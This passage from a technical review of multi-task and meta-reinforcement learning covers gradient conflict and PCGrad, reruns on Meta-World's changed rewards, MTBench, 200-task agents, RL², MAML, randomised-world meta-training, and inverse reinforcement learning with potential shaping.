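PCGrad improves both tasks, whereas the ordinary step makes the button task worse. But the ordinary step reduces the total loss slightly more, because it follows the steepest slope of the total. PCGrad can therefore do better on the total only because of curvature. Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad's step gives a total loss at least as low as the ordinary step does if the gradients conflict strongly enough given their difference in size, the curvature is high and the step is large. In an experiment with two Meta-World tasks, they found that the conditions on conflict and curvature usually held until the agent began to learn the second task.

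With more than two tasks, PCGrad repeats the projection for each pair, in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) argues that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes convergence hard to prove. The random order is important in practice, which the paper takes as a sign that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, nothing is left after projection, and training can stop short of the best solution.

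Yu and colleagues reported that SAC with PCGrad learned all the tasks in MT10 and about 70% of those in MT50, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half in either set. Agents trained on a single task each eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more steps on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50. These results made gradient conflict a leading explanation for why multi-task learning is difficult.

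### A change of rewards that nobody documented

For *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues tried to reproduce several published results. Their PCGrad agent reached only 70.5% on MT10 and 45.8% on MT50. They suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available.

They also found that Meta-World's developers had replaced its reward functions after the first release without documenting the change, so researchers were comparing success rates from agents trained on different rewards. The developers had based the old rewards, V1, on a fixed sequence of movements for picking up and placing an object, and had deleted steps to adapt them to other tasks. The new rewards, V2, score how well the robot meets a set of conditions, such as gripping the object. V2 gives each condition a value between 0 and 1, combines these values and multiplies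 the result by 10, so the rewards have a similar scale in every task.

McLean and colleagues reran three methods on both versions. Besides PaCo, they tested Soft Modularization, in which a second network sets how much each task uses each part of the main network, and MOORE, which combines several expert networks and forces them to represent the situation in different ways. All figures are success rates in per cent.

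| Task set and source of the score | Soft Modularization | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10, as published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| MT10, rerun on V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| MT10, rerun on V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| MT50, as published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| MT50, rerun on V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| MT50, rerun on V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

Soft Modularization came first of the three methods on MT10 when all of them trained on the same rewards, whether V1 or V2. The published figures put it last, almost 17 points behind MOORE, but its score came from the V1 rewards and the other two scores came from V2. Several years of apparent progress on this benchmark were therefore due at least partly to the change in rewards.

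The change of rewards does not explain every difference. Sun and colleagues had already used V2 when they got 85.4% with PaCo, so the rerun's lower score of 73.6% must have another explanation. An appendix to *Meta-World+* lists PaCo's published score as 71.6%, which Sun and colleagues reported for PaCo without its resets, so the rerun may have left the resets out too. Soft Modularization's scores varied even more between implementations, from 63.0% when Sun and colleagues ran it on V2 to 84.9% when McLean and colleagues did. *Meta-World+* gives MOORE's score on MT50 as 65.3% in the main comparison and 72.0% in the appendix, so the ranking of methods on MT50 is uncertain.

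McLean and colleagues attribute the higher success rates on V2 to the value function, the network that estimates future reward. They trained the same SAC agent on both versions and found that the network's error was much lower on V2, where the agent also succeeded more often. The result fits the earlier example with rewards of 1,200 and 10, but the two errors are hard to compare because larger rewards produce larger errors even when the predictions are equally accurate in relative terms. Removing the value function would be a more direct test.

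### MTBench

Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, ran that test as part of a new benchmark, MTBench. It has Meta-World's 50 manipulation tasks and 20 locomotion tasks, in which a four-legged robot has to climb boxes, cross stepping stones or weave between poles. A single graphics processor simulates many copies at once. On the random-goal version of MT10, a PPO agent finished 200 million steps in about 22 minutes, while SAC took about 12 hours.

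Joshi and colleagues replaced Meta-World's arm with a different model and adjusted the rewards, so their scores aren't comparable with those above. They trained each method ten times for a billion steps with random positions. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the success rate. All the methods except the last are versions of PPO.

| Method | MT10 | MT50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 87.0–88.0% | 60.9–65.4% |
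| Separate output layer for each task | 81.4–88.2% | 71.5–76.6% |
| PCGrad | 83.2–88.3% | 55.5–64.1% |
| CAGrad, the method from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent* | 79.2–86.3% | 64.8–70.5% |
| FAMO, which adjusts the weight of each task's loss | 82.5–91.6% | 73.3–75.8% |
| PaCo | 81.6–86.6% | 67.0–73.3% |
| Soft Modularization | 80.2–85.7% | 65.1–69.9% |
| MOORE with separate output layers | 83.9–89.0% | 77.4–82.2% |
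| GRPO, without a value function | 88.3–94.0% | 73.3–75.6% |

None of the special network designs clearly outperformed ordinary joint training on ten tasks, but most did on 50, where MOORE led by about 16 points. Joshi and colleagues conclude that resolving gradient conflicts consistently improves performance, but their figures contain little evidence that PCGrad helps. On MT50, its interval overlaps that of ordinary training and is slightly lower. The clear gain came from FAMO, which rebalances the tasks without projecting gradients.

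The evidence on value functions is stronger. Joshi and colleagues measured the gradients and found conflicts mainly in the value network rather than the policy network. They then trained agents with GRPO, which uses the total reward of whole episodes instead of a learned value estimate. The average on MT50 rose from 63.3% to 74.5%, without any design specific to multi-task learning. This supports McLean and colleagues' explanation, although each update also used complete episodes and therefore more data, which may account for some of the gain.

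In the locomotion tasks, the robot earns reward for moving towards the next waypoint and gets no guidance on how to pass an obstacle. The score is the share of waypoints it reaches. On terrain of mixed difficulty, ordinary joint training reached 54.5%, PCGrad 56.0% and PaCo 58.7%, but MOORE only 46.8%, so the best method on one set of tasks can be among the worst on another. A simple curriculum helped more than any of these methods, raising ordinary joint training to 68.1%. The robot started on the easiest terrain of each kind and moved to harder terrain once it had covered 80% of a course.

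### Forty, 160 and 200 tasks

Adding tasks to a network of fixed size usually lowers its average score. Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer*, measured this decline by training agents on recorded data from up to 160 control tasks. A small network's normalised score fell from 82.4 with ten tasks to 65.1 with 80 and 61.5 with 160. Most of the drop, and most of the loss of agreement between the tasks' gradients, came in the first few dozen tasks. A network over 100 times larger scored higher but still declined, with 88.2, 75.7 and 71.7 for the same numbers of tasks. Kong and colleagues got better results by dividing the tasks into small groups and training a separate expert on each.

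Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A GPU-Parallel Framework for Heterogeneous Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained one agent on 40 manipulation tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each. The agent earned reward for success and for staying close to a demonstration. Their method gave more weight to tasks on which the agent was falling behind, and put less pressure on it to copy the demonstrations as its success rate rose. The agent succeeded in 90.1% of attempts, compared with 82.3% for the strongest baseline, which used FAMO's weighting. The difference was largest on tasks with many steps, where the success rates were 70.0% and 53.3%.

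The test again used the 40 training tasks, but with the objects in new positions drawn from the range the demonstrations covered, so it included some interpolation between contexts. A version of the agent trained on four tasks succeeded 82.5% of the time on a real robot arm without further training.

Hansen, Su and Wang's MMBench is much broader, with 200 tasks from ten domains, including walking robots, robot arms, mazes, Atari games and a new collection of small arcade games. The agents' bodies differ, so the benchmark pads every observation to 128 numbers and every action to 16, and marks which are in use. The label is a written description of the robot and its task, such as "Push the soccer ball to the goal location." A pretrained language model turns this text into numbers for the agent.

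Hansen and colleagues' agent, Newt, learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. Before each move, it uses the model to compare possible sequences of actions. Newt first trained on 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task, then practised for 100 million steps, or half a million per task on average. Its average score, normalised across tasks, was 0.438, higher than the scores of PPO and FastTD3, a fast method that estimates the value of actions. In three domains, including Atari, Newt often did little better than an agent that copied the demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues suggest that this is because the tasks in those domains have too little in common.

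Without a task label, Newt's score fell to 0.371, with the largest drop in domains such as RoboDesk where the tasks look alike. A task number worked as well as the written description on the training tasks, but only the description gives the agent information about a task it has not trained on.

Newt combines several techniques, so its score does not show which of them matter. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it needs to plan. Like Newt, the paper's agent, MR.Q, learns to predict the next state and reward, but only to help its network form a useful representation of the situation. It then chooses actions directly, without planning. When both agents trained on all 200 tasks, MR.Q learned faster, scoring 0.11 against Newt's 0.08 after 2 million steps. Its lead then settled at 5–8%, and the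 two had similar scores by the end of training.

Another comparison complicates the paper's emphasis on representations. Obando-Ceron and colleagues removed the predictive part of MR.Q, leaving a fairly standard agent that received the raw observation and the encoded description. This simpler agent did at least as well as Newt in the four domains they tested. MR.Q beat the simpler agent in three of the four, so prediction helped, but much of the advantage over Newt remained without it. Most of these runs lasted 10 million steps, a tenth of the training Hansen and colleagues gave Newt, and short runs favour agents that learn quickly at the start.

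### Tasks left out of training

Both teams also tested their agents on tasks kept out of training. Hansen and colleagues used 20 such tasks, some with unfamiliar robots, and let Newt practise each one separately without demonstrations. Before any practice, its average score was 0.192, compared with 0.013 for an untrained network. After 100,000 steps, Newt reached 0.868 and the other network reached 0.480. Joint training clearly helped Newt with new tasks, but it still needed practice to perform well.

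The written descriptions sometimes hindered Newt. In six tasks that required pushing an unfamiliar object, it succeeded in 0.3% of attempts when the instruction named the object correctly. When Hansen and colleagues replaced the name with "cube", a word from Newt's training, the rate rose to 21.0%. In tasks that required picking up an object, the success rate was 10.5% with the correct name and 0% with "cube". Newt had little opportunity to learn what individual words mean because it had only one fixed instruction for each of 200 tasks.

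Obando-Ceron and colleagues held out 28 tasks and compared MR.Q with Newt after both had trained on the other 200. MR.Q started at 0.13 and Newt at 0.09. After 200,000 steps of practice on each task, MR.Q reached 0.62 and Newt reached 0.55. MR.Q finished ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks. This comparison shows which agent transfers better, but not how much either gained from its earlier training.

Newer work makes testing transfer to new tasks a standard part of the design. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) extends MMBench with ten tasks reserved for this purpose. *Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* (2026) starts with agents trained on 70 tasks and trains them jointly on ten new ones. It also measures their performance on the original 70, since an agent that forgets old tasks as it learns new ones has lost the main benefit of joint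 training.

Newt's results show that training on 200 tasks is better than no training, but not whether 200 tasks are better than 50. Answering that would require training agents on different numbers of tasks, with the same total practice, and testing them on the same new tasks. In the closest experiment to this, McLean and colleagues trained a meta-learning agent on Meta-World sets with 10, 25 and 45 training tasks, and it performed about equally well with all three.

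## Learning a new task from a few attempts

Newt, the agent trained on 200 tasks, needed up to 100,000 steps of practice to do well at a new one. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent specifically to learn new tasks with less practice.

### Two loops

As before, the inner loop $f_\theta$ turns experience of a task into a policy, and the outer loop adjusts $\theta$. Let $\mathcal{D}_i$ be the experience the agent collects during its adaptation episodes in task $i$. If only the next episode counts, the outer loop searches for

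$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\mathcal{R}_i\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{D}_i)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{R}_i(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in task $i$, and the average runs over tasks and over the experience collected in them. After training, the researcher freezes $\theta$, runs the inner loop on held-out tasks and records the return.

In supervised learning, the learner is given its examples. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reinforcement learning agent collects its own, so $\mathcal{D}_i$ depends on how it behaves. A clumsy first attempt that reveals the goal can be more useful than a neat one that doesn't. The outer loop can therefore teach an agent how to explore as well as how to use what it finds.

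### Adapting through memory

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, put the inner loop in the memory of a recurrent network. Such a network carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task at random and clear the hidden state.
2. At each step, give the network the current state, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network updates its hidden state and chooses an action.
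3. When an episode ends, start another in the same task and keep the hidden state.
4. After a fixed number of episodes, end the trial. Once many trials are complete, adjust the network's weights to increase the total reward per trial.

While the agent learns a task, only its hidden state changes. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the weights in the outer loop. Rewards from every episode of the trial count towards the objective, so exploration is worthwhile only if it leads to enough extra reward later in the trial to make up for the reward lost while exploring.

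In RL², as in the epistemic POMDP, the agent never observes which task it is in. In the epistemic POMDP this uncertainty appears only at test time, but an RL² agent also faces it throughout training, so it has a reason to learn how to explore.

Duan and colleagues first tested the method on bandit problems, in which each of several slot machines pays out with an unknown probability. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the trained network averaged 83.5 payouts. The Gittins index, a classic method with an optimality guarantee for a closely related problem, averaged 82.8, and random choices averaged 49.9. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network did worse than the Gittins index, averaging 438.9 payouts against 463.7. The same network matched the Gittins index when trained to copy its choices, so it could represent a better strategy than the one the outer loop had found.

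A similar pattern appeared in small decision processes with random rules, each with ten states and five actions. Over ten episodes, the network collected 156.2 points, more than the best hand-designed algorithm's 150.2. Over 100 episodes, it collected 1,914, fewer than the best alternative's 1,974.

The third test used mazes that the agent saw from a first-person view. Within a trial, the walls and the target stayed in place, so an agent that found the target once could go straight to it the next time. The agent trained on 1,000 small mazes with two episodes in each. It then played up to five episodes in each of 1,000 new mazes, and in larger ones. The table shows the average number of steps in successful episodes.

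| Episode | Small mazes | Large mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |

The drop from the first episode to the second is direct evidence that the agent used what it had learned. In 92% of the small mazes and 71% of the large ones, its second route was as short as its first or shorter. It did not improve further in later episodes, which went beyond its training, and it sometimes forgot the target and searched again. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and results varied greatly between runs.

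### Adapting by gradient steps

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML, which keeps ordinary gradient descent as the learning rule and trains the initial weights $\theta$ so that one gradient step on a new task produces a good policy.

For each task in a batch, the agent plays a number of episodes with the policy $\theta$ and uses them to estimate the gradient of its return. One step along that gradient gives the adapted weights

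$$\theta_i' = \theta + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}_i(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The agent then plays new episodes with $\theta_i'$. The outer loop changes the initial weights to improve the results of these new episodes:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i \mathcal{R}_i(\theta_i')$$

Here $\beta$ is the step size of the outer loop. The episodes before the inner step do not count towards the objective.

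The outer update must account for how changing $\theta$ alters the inner gradient step, which requires second derivatives. Finn and colleagues also tested the method without them. On an image classification test with one example per class, accuracy was 48.1% without second derivatives and 48.7% with them, so most of the benefit came from measuring performance after the inner step.

Hoppmann and Scholz describe a limit of the approach, which is that it assumes one starting point can be within a few steps of good weights for every task. They also cite evidence that the early layers of a MAML network hardly change while it learns a task. This suggests that the outer loop finds features that are useful for many tasks, more than weights that are especially quick to change.

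### The cheetah tasks

One of the best-known tests of MAML uses a simulated two-dimensional cheetah. The reward at each step is the cheetah's forward speed in one task and its backward speed in the other. The observations are the same in both tasks, so the agent can work out which way to run only from the reward.

A simplified cheetah with one weight, $\theta$, shows what MAML changes. Its speed is $\tanh\theta$, which lies between −1 (backwards) and 1 (forwards). The reward is $\tanh\theta$ in the forward task and $-\tanh\theta$ in the backward task. Without adaptation, the average reward is therefore always zero, so joint training on both tasks does not favour any value of $\theta$.

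With a step size of 1, the inner loop adds $1-\tanh^2\theta$ to the weight in the forward task and subtracts it in the backward task. At $\theta = 0$, the cheetah stands still, and after one step it runs at 0.76 in the correct direction in either task. At $\theta = 2$, it already runs forwards at 0.96, and the curve is so flat that one step barely changes its speed. It still runs forwards in the backward task, so the average reward over the two tasks is only 0.005. MAML therefore moves the weight to zero, where a single step makes the greatest difference.

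In the full cheetah task, the policy was a network with two layers of 100 units, and each gradient step used 20 episodes of 200 time steps. Finn and colleagues compared MAML with a policy trained jointly on the same tasks, a policy with random initial weights and an oracle that received the goal as an input. When the goal was a direction or a speed, MAML adapted well within two or three gradient steps, much faster than the jointly trained policy or the one with random weights. Joint training was in some cases a worse starting point than random weights. The simplified cheetah suggests one possible reason, which is that a policy that already strongly favours one direction can be slow to reverse.

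No fixed policy can do well in both directions, so a high average shows that the agent responds to its reward. But there are only two tasks and the agent has to train on both, which leaves none to hold out. The test therefore shows that the agent can choose between two behaviours it already knows, but doesn't measure whether it can learn a new one.

The speed version offers any number of tasks. Each has a target speed $g$ between 0 and 2, and the reward at each step is $-|v-g|$, where $v$ is the cheetah's current speed. A researcher can hold out some targets, but the tasks differ only in this one number, and almost any new target lies between two used in training. The agent can also work out the target from one or two rewards. If it runs at 0.5 and receives −0.7, the target must be 1.2, because the other solution, −0.2, is outside the range. If it runs at 1 and receives −0.4, the target is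 either 0.6 or 1.4, and the agent can determine which from one more reward at a different speed.

In benchmarks where an agent must run at a target speed, it learns during training how to run at any speed requested, so at test time it only has to estimate the target. According to Hoppmann and Scholz, researchers have since concluded that such benchmarks are too simple to evaluate adaptation, and have turned to more varied environments with rarer rewards.

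### Held-out robot tasks

Meta-World's three meta-learning tests use the robot arm and tasks described above. ML1 covers one task at a time, which can be reaching, pushing, or picking up and placing an object. According to the Farama Foundation, an agent trains on 50 random arrangements of the object and goal, then is tested on ten others. The agent cannot see the goal's position. Like the cheetah's target speeds, the test arrangements are new contexts of a familiar task.

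ML10 and ML45 hold out whole tasks. An agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then has to learn five others, with no label to identify them. The training tasks share some structure with the test tasks by design, since an agent trained only to push objects could hardly learn to open a door in a few attempts.

In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues compared MAML and RL² with the benchmark's old and new rewards, using ten training runs for each combination. In each test task, an agent had ten episodes to adapt and was then scored on three episodes for each goal position. On both ML10 and ML45, they found no statistically significant difference between MAML with the old rewards, MAML with the new ones and RL² with the new ones. RL² did much worse with the old rewards. It takes the reward as an input to its network, and the old rewards differed greatly in size between tasks.

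MAML handled the old rewards better than most multi-task methods did. McLean and colleagues attribute this to how the agents estimate future reward. The meta-learning agents fit a simple linear formula to each batch of experience, which keeps updates moderate in size, whereas the multi-task agents train a value network, which works poorly with large differences in scale.

McLean and colleagues call the overall success rates on held-out tasks modest. Current methods struggle less with ML1, which tests new positions within one task. ML10 is a large step up because it tests new tasks after training on only ten tasks. McLean and colleagues recommend benchmarks that fill this gap with a wider and more finely graded range of tasks, perhaps including different robot bodies.

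### Hidden rules and larger sets of tasks

One way to get more tasks is to build them by combining parts. *Meta-World+* cites the 2021 benchmark Alchemy as an example. Alchemy's tasks imitate chemistry, and the agent has to explore and reason about cause and effect to work out hidden rules, not just estimate one hidden number as in the cheetah's speed tasks.

DeepMind's XLand offers a vast space of tasks for one or several agents in a three-dimensional world where rewards are rare. DeepMind used it to train the Adaptive Agent, which Hoppmann and Scholz treat as the culmination of the line of research that began with MAML and RL². Like RL², this agent adapts through memory, but its memory is a transformer that can draw on a long record of the agent's experience. The agent also learns to predict future rewards and the results of its actions. It gets between one and six attempts at a task and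 receives this number as an input, so it can adjust how much it explores.

Most of the possible tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so DeepMind tried two ways to select useful ones. The first runs the current agent for ten episodes in a candidate task, alongside a policy that does nothing. It adds the task to training only if the agent does neither too well nor too badly, the agent's results vary enough to suggest that it can learn, and the idle policy does poorly. The second is a version of PLR, the method that returns to the most instructive Procgen levels. Both made learning faster and improved performance on new tasks. PLR was slightly better, especially when the agent had more attempts.

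The Adaptive Agent adapted to new tasks about as well and as quickly as people, though there were some tasks that neither could solve. It could also improve markedly after a single expert demonstration. Training on a larger pool of tasks always raised its median score, and the gain was greater with larger networks and longer memories. Large networks overfitted when the pool was small.

Whether a larger network helped depended on how it was trained. A network of 256 million weights trained from scratch did worse than one of 23 million. But a network of the larger size clearly outperformed both when a smaller, already trained agent guided the early part of its training.

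### Randomised worlds

XLand's tasks still share a physical world. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) removes it by using AnyMDP, a generator that creates decision processes whose states are just numbers, with random transitions and rewards. An agent can't rely on doors opening or objects falling, because only the general structure of a decision problem carries over from one task to the next.

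Decision processes generated purely at random tend to be trivial, because an agent that acts at random soon visits every state. AnyMDP avoids this by putting the states in order. An action can move the agent only a limited distance along this order, and the most valuable state is at the far end. Under random play, the chance of being in a state falls exponentially with its position. If each state is half as likely as the one before, random play reaches the sixteenth about once in 65,000 steps, so the agent has to use what it has learned to get further.

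Wang and colleagues trained an agent called OmniRL on 512,000 sequences of 12,000 steps each, from generated tasks with 16 to 128 states and five actions. The outer loop used supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. Because the rules of each generated task are known, a program can calculate the best action in every state, and the network learned to predict that action at each step from the history so far. Other policies, from greedy ones to learning algorithms, produced the histories, which therefore contained many mistakes like those the network would make when choosing its own actions. At test time, the network learns from its own actions and rewards while its weights stay fixed.

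The table compares it with PPO and Q-learning, two algorithms that learn each task from scratch. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state. A score of 0% equals random play and 100% equals the best possible policy. The number of steps is how many each method took to come within 1% of its best result.

| Environment | OmniRL | Q-learning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyMDP, 16 states | 95.3% (2,000 steps) | 92.0% (297,000) | 90.6% (476,000) |
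| AnyMDP, 128 states | 80.2% (36,300) | 73.2% (1.8 million) | 49.0% (1.3 million) |
| Bandit with five machines | 82.5% (103) | 92.1% (100) | 95.6% (1,200) |
| Cliff Walking | 100% (3,000) | 100% (3,100) | 95.9% (99,300) |
| Frozen Lake, slippery | 79.5% (7,700) | 96.0% (208,000) | 95.6% (73,600) |
| Pendulum, normal gravity | 73.4% (33,000) | 90.2% (2 million) | 98.3% (186,000) |

OmniRL never trained on the last four environments. It usually learned far faster than the other methods, but in three of the four it ended up clearly worse. For OmniRL, the researchers divided Pendulum's continuous observations into 60 categories and had to adjust the rewards of some tasks. The scores are the best that each method reached within 10,000 episodes, so they overstate how well all three perform.

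The way the generator builds its tasks greatly affected performance. A version of OmniRL trained on Garnet, an older generator of random decision processes without the ordered states, did well on new Garnet tasks. But it scored only 47.8% on AnyMDP tasks with 16 states and did no better than random play on Pendulum.

Wang and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment that would show whether Newt benefited from having 200 tasks rather than 50. They trained four networks on 128,000 sequences each, varying the number of tasks the sequences came from, and tested all four on the same kinds of new task. They measured the percentage by which experience of a task reduced a network's error in predicting the best action.

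| Training tasks | Largest reduction, training tasks | Steps to reach 80% | Largest reduction, new tasks | Steps to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 81% | 880 | 17.9% | never |
| 1,000 | over 65% | not reached | 38.0% | never |
| 10,000 | at least 86.6% | 2,400 | 84.4% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | at least 84.5% | 5,200 | at least 84.8% | 5,100 |

The network trained on 100 tasks had largely memorised them. It needed only 880 steps to recognise which one it was in, but performed poorly on any other task. The network trained on 128,000 tasks took about six times as long on its training tasks, but learned new tasks as well as those. With up to 10,000 training tasks, training for too long worsened performance on new tasks while performance on the training tasks kept improving.

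This may explain why McLean and colleagues found that MAML did equally well with 10, 25 and 45 robot tasks, since all three numbers could be too small. But robot tasks have much more in common than random decision processes do, so an agent could need far fewer than 10,000 of them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge an agent by its performance late in a long trial, because a score from the first few attempts favours memorisation. Their table supports the point about memorisation, but only where test tasks resemble training tasks. On new tasks, the narrowly trained networks never caught up with the broadly trained ones. For someone whose robot can fail only three times, the early attempts matter most. A curve covering the whole trial shows both early and late performance.

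### A current comparison

The agent in *METTA*, published in October 2026, has two kinds of memory. Within an episode, it uses a small network that takes a gradient step at every moment, learning to predict one encoding of its experience from another. This memory works by changing weights, so it borrows from both earlier approaches. At the end of each episode, the agent stores a short summary, and in later episodes it retrieves the summaries that seem relevant.

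The paper compares the agent with several methods, including RL² and MAML, using five training runs for each. On ML1, the agent's success rate rose quickly over the first few attempts. On ML10 and ML45, it outperformed the other methods by a large margin, both on new arrangements of the training tasks and on the five held-out tasks. It succeeded on the held-out tasks more than half the time, a rate up to about 40 percentage points higher than that of other methods.

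That is a strong result for this benchmark, but five tasks are a small sample, and mastering one task instead of failing it changes the average by 20 points. In *METTA*, the agent can also see the goal on ML10 and ML45, which makes the test easier in that respect than the version in *Meta-World+*, which describes the goal as hidden in all meta-learning tests. The positions of the object and goal may also change between attempts, so the agent needs to remember the kind of task but not their locations.

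Without its summaries of earlier episodes, the agent's success on ML10's held-out tasks stayed around 30%. Switching off the gradient steps within episodes, while keeping the summaries, made little difference on those tasks. In pushing tasks with a hidden goal, however, the agent without gradient steps did much worse than the complete agent on its first attempt and had still not caught up after 25 attempts.

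### Adaptation or a good fixed policy

An agent that scores highly after ten attempts might have scored just as well at the start, so the score alone doesn't prove that it learned anything. Hoppmann and Scholz therefore distinguish performance from adaptation speed, the slope of the agent's score plotted against the number of attempts or gradient steps. They also separate adaptation speed from sample efficiency, which depends on the amount of experience. An agent can improve greatly in one gradient step and still need thousands of moves to calculate that step.

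A rising curve, like the one from the first to the second maze episode in RL², is good evidence of adaptation, but a flat curve is ambiguous. Hoppmann and Scholz describe results on Meta-World's pushing task in which the success rate of TrMRL, a transformer-based agent, stays at about half across attempts. The agent may have found out all it could within its first attempt, or it may have learned one movement that happens to suit half of the goals.

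One remedy is to calculate what a fixed policy would score. In the cheetah's speed tasks, always running at a speed of 1 loses 0.5 points per step on average, or 50 points in an episode of 100 steps and 100 points in one of 200, ignoring the time it takes to accelerate. Hoppmann and Scholz report that several memory-based agents lose only about 25 points from the first episode onwards, so these agents must be adapting within the episode, even though their curves are nearly flat. In the same comparison, MAML loses about 150 points, more than the constant speed would lose at either episode length.

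Another check is to clear the agent's memory between attempts, or switch off part of it, as *METTA* does. If the score stays the same, the agent was not carrying anything useful from one attempt to the next. *METTA* never removes both kinds of memory at once, so its ML10 results don't show how well a policy with no memory would do. On tasks with a visible goal, such a policy could achieve a considerable share of the 30%.

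A third remedy is to look at what the agent does. *METTA* includes a maze in which the only reward is at the goal, with 100 training tasks and 24 held-out ones. For each pair of consecutive episodes, the paper divides the number of cells visited in both by the number visited in either. An agent that learns from failure should try somewhere new, which lowers this figure. TrMRL scored 1.0, so it searched the same cells every time. The new agent scored 0.79 and covered 45% of the maze, compared with 33% for TrMRL. It needed an average of 195 steps per episode, down from 373 for TrMRL.

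### Comparing results across papers

What counts as "a few attempts" varies widely between experiments. The table shows how much experience of a single new task some of them allow.

| Experiment | Experience of the new task |
|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues, small mazes | Two to five episodes of up to 250 steps |
| Finn and colleagues, cheetah | 20 episodes of 200 steps for each gradient step, so 12,000 steps for three |
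| *Meta-World+*, ML10 and ML45 | Ten episodes before scoring |
| *METTA*, Meta-World | Up to 25 episodes of 500 steps |
| Wang and colleagues, AnyMDP | About 2,000 steps with 16 states and 36,000 with 128 |

Hoppmann and Scholz find that papers also use different benchmarks and different measures, often without defining them. "Performance" usually means the total reward after adaptation, and readers have to judge the speed of adaptation from graphs. The review offers formal definitions, but these cannot put rewards from different tasks on a common scale, because the rewards may represent different objectives.

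Their own review shows how hard it is to draw conclusions from published graphs. It lists RL² among the agents that do well on the cheetah's speed tasks from the first episode, but elsewhere cites the same two graphs as evidence that RL² performs very poorly in the long run on tasks of this kind. Both could be true if RL² started well and other agents overtook it, but the review concludes that the graphs are not enough to explain why RL² behaves as it does.

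Rerunning every method under the same conditions avoids much of this. *METTA* gives all its agents the same amount of training, the same held-out tasks and the same test. However, it uses each earlier method's default settings and deliberately keeps training short, so a method that learns slowly in training but eventually adapts better would look weak.

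## Goals shown only by demonstration

The benchmarks described so far all specify their goals with a reward function. Toyer and colleagues contrast this with imitation learning, in which the learner must first work out what the demonstrator wanted, usually without being able to ask.

The simplest imitation methods train an agent to copy the demonstrator's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains an agent to maximise it. In principle, an inferred reward should carry over to new surroundings better than copied actions, because the goal often stays the same even where different surroundings call for different actions. However, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

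### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the complete set of reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. Let $R$ be a list of rewards, one for arriving in each state. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ the table for an agent that always takes action $a$. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$ and in every state,

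$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \geq 0$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state to an agent that follows $\pi$. The inequality therefore means that the agent could never do better by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

A reward of zero everywhere always makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, since it makes all behaviour equally good. If a reward function makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, so does any positive multiple of it. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a single reward function, but the demonstrations don't show that it is the right one.

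A year earlier, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* had described another set of changes that leave the best behaviour the same. Potential shaping assigns an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and adds a term to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

States that end an episode have a potential of zero. Over an episode, each potential that one step adds is subtracted again at the next, so only the first remains:

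$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount.

For example, a robot pushes a block from a starting cell through a middle cell into a corner, where it earns 1 point and the episode ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its return is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. If the middle cell has a potential of 0.5 and the other two have a potential of 0, the first push earns 0.45 and the second 0.5, so the return is still $0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. The robot gains nothing by pushing the block back and forth, even though the new reward makes the middle cell look like a goal in itself. Pushing the block back to the start earns $-0.5$, which is discounted to $-0.45$ and cancels the 0.45 from the first push.

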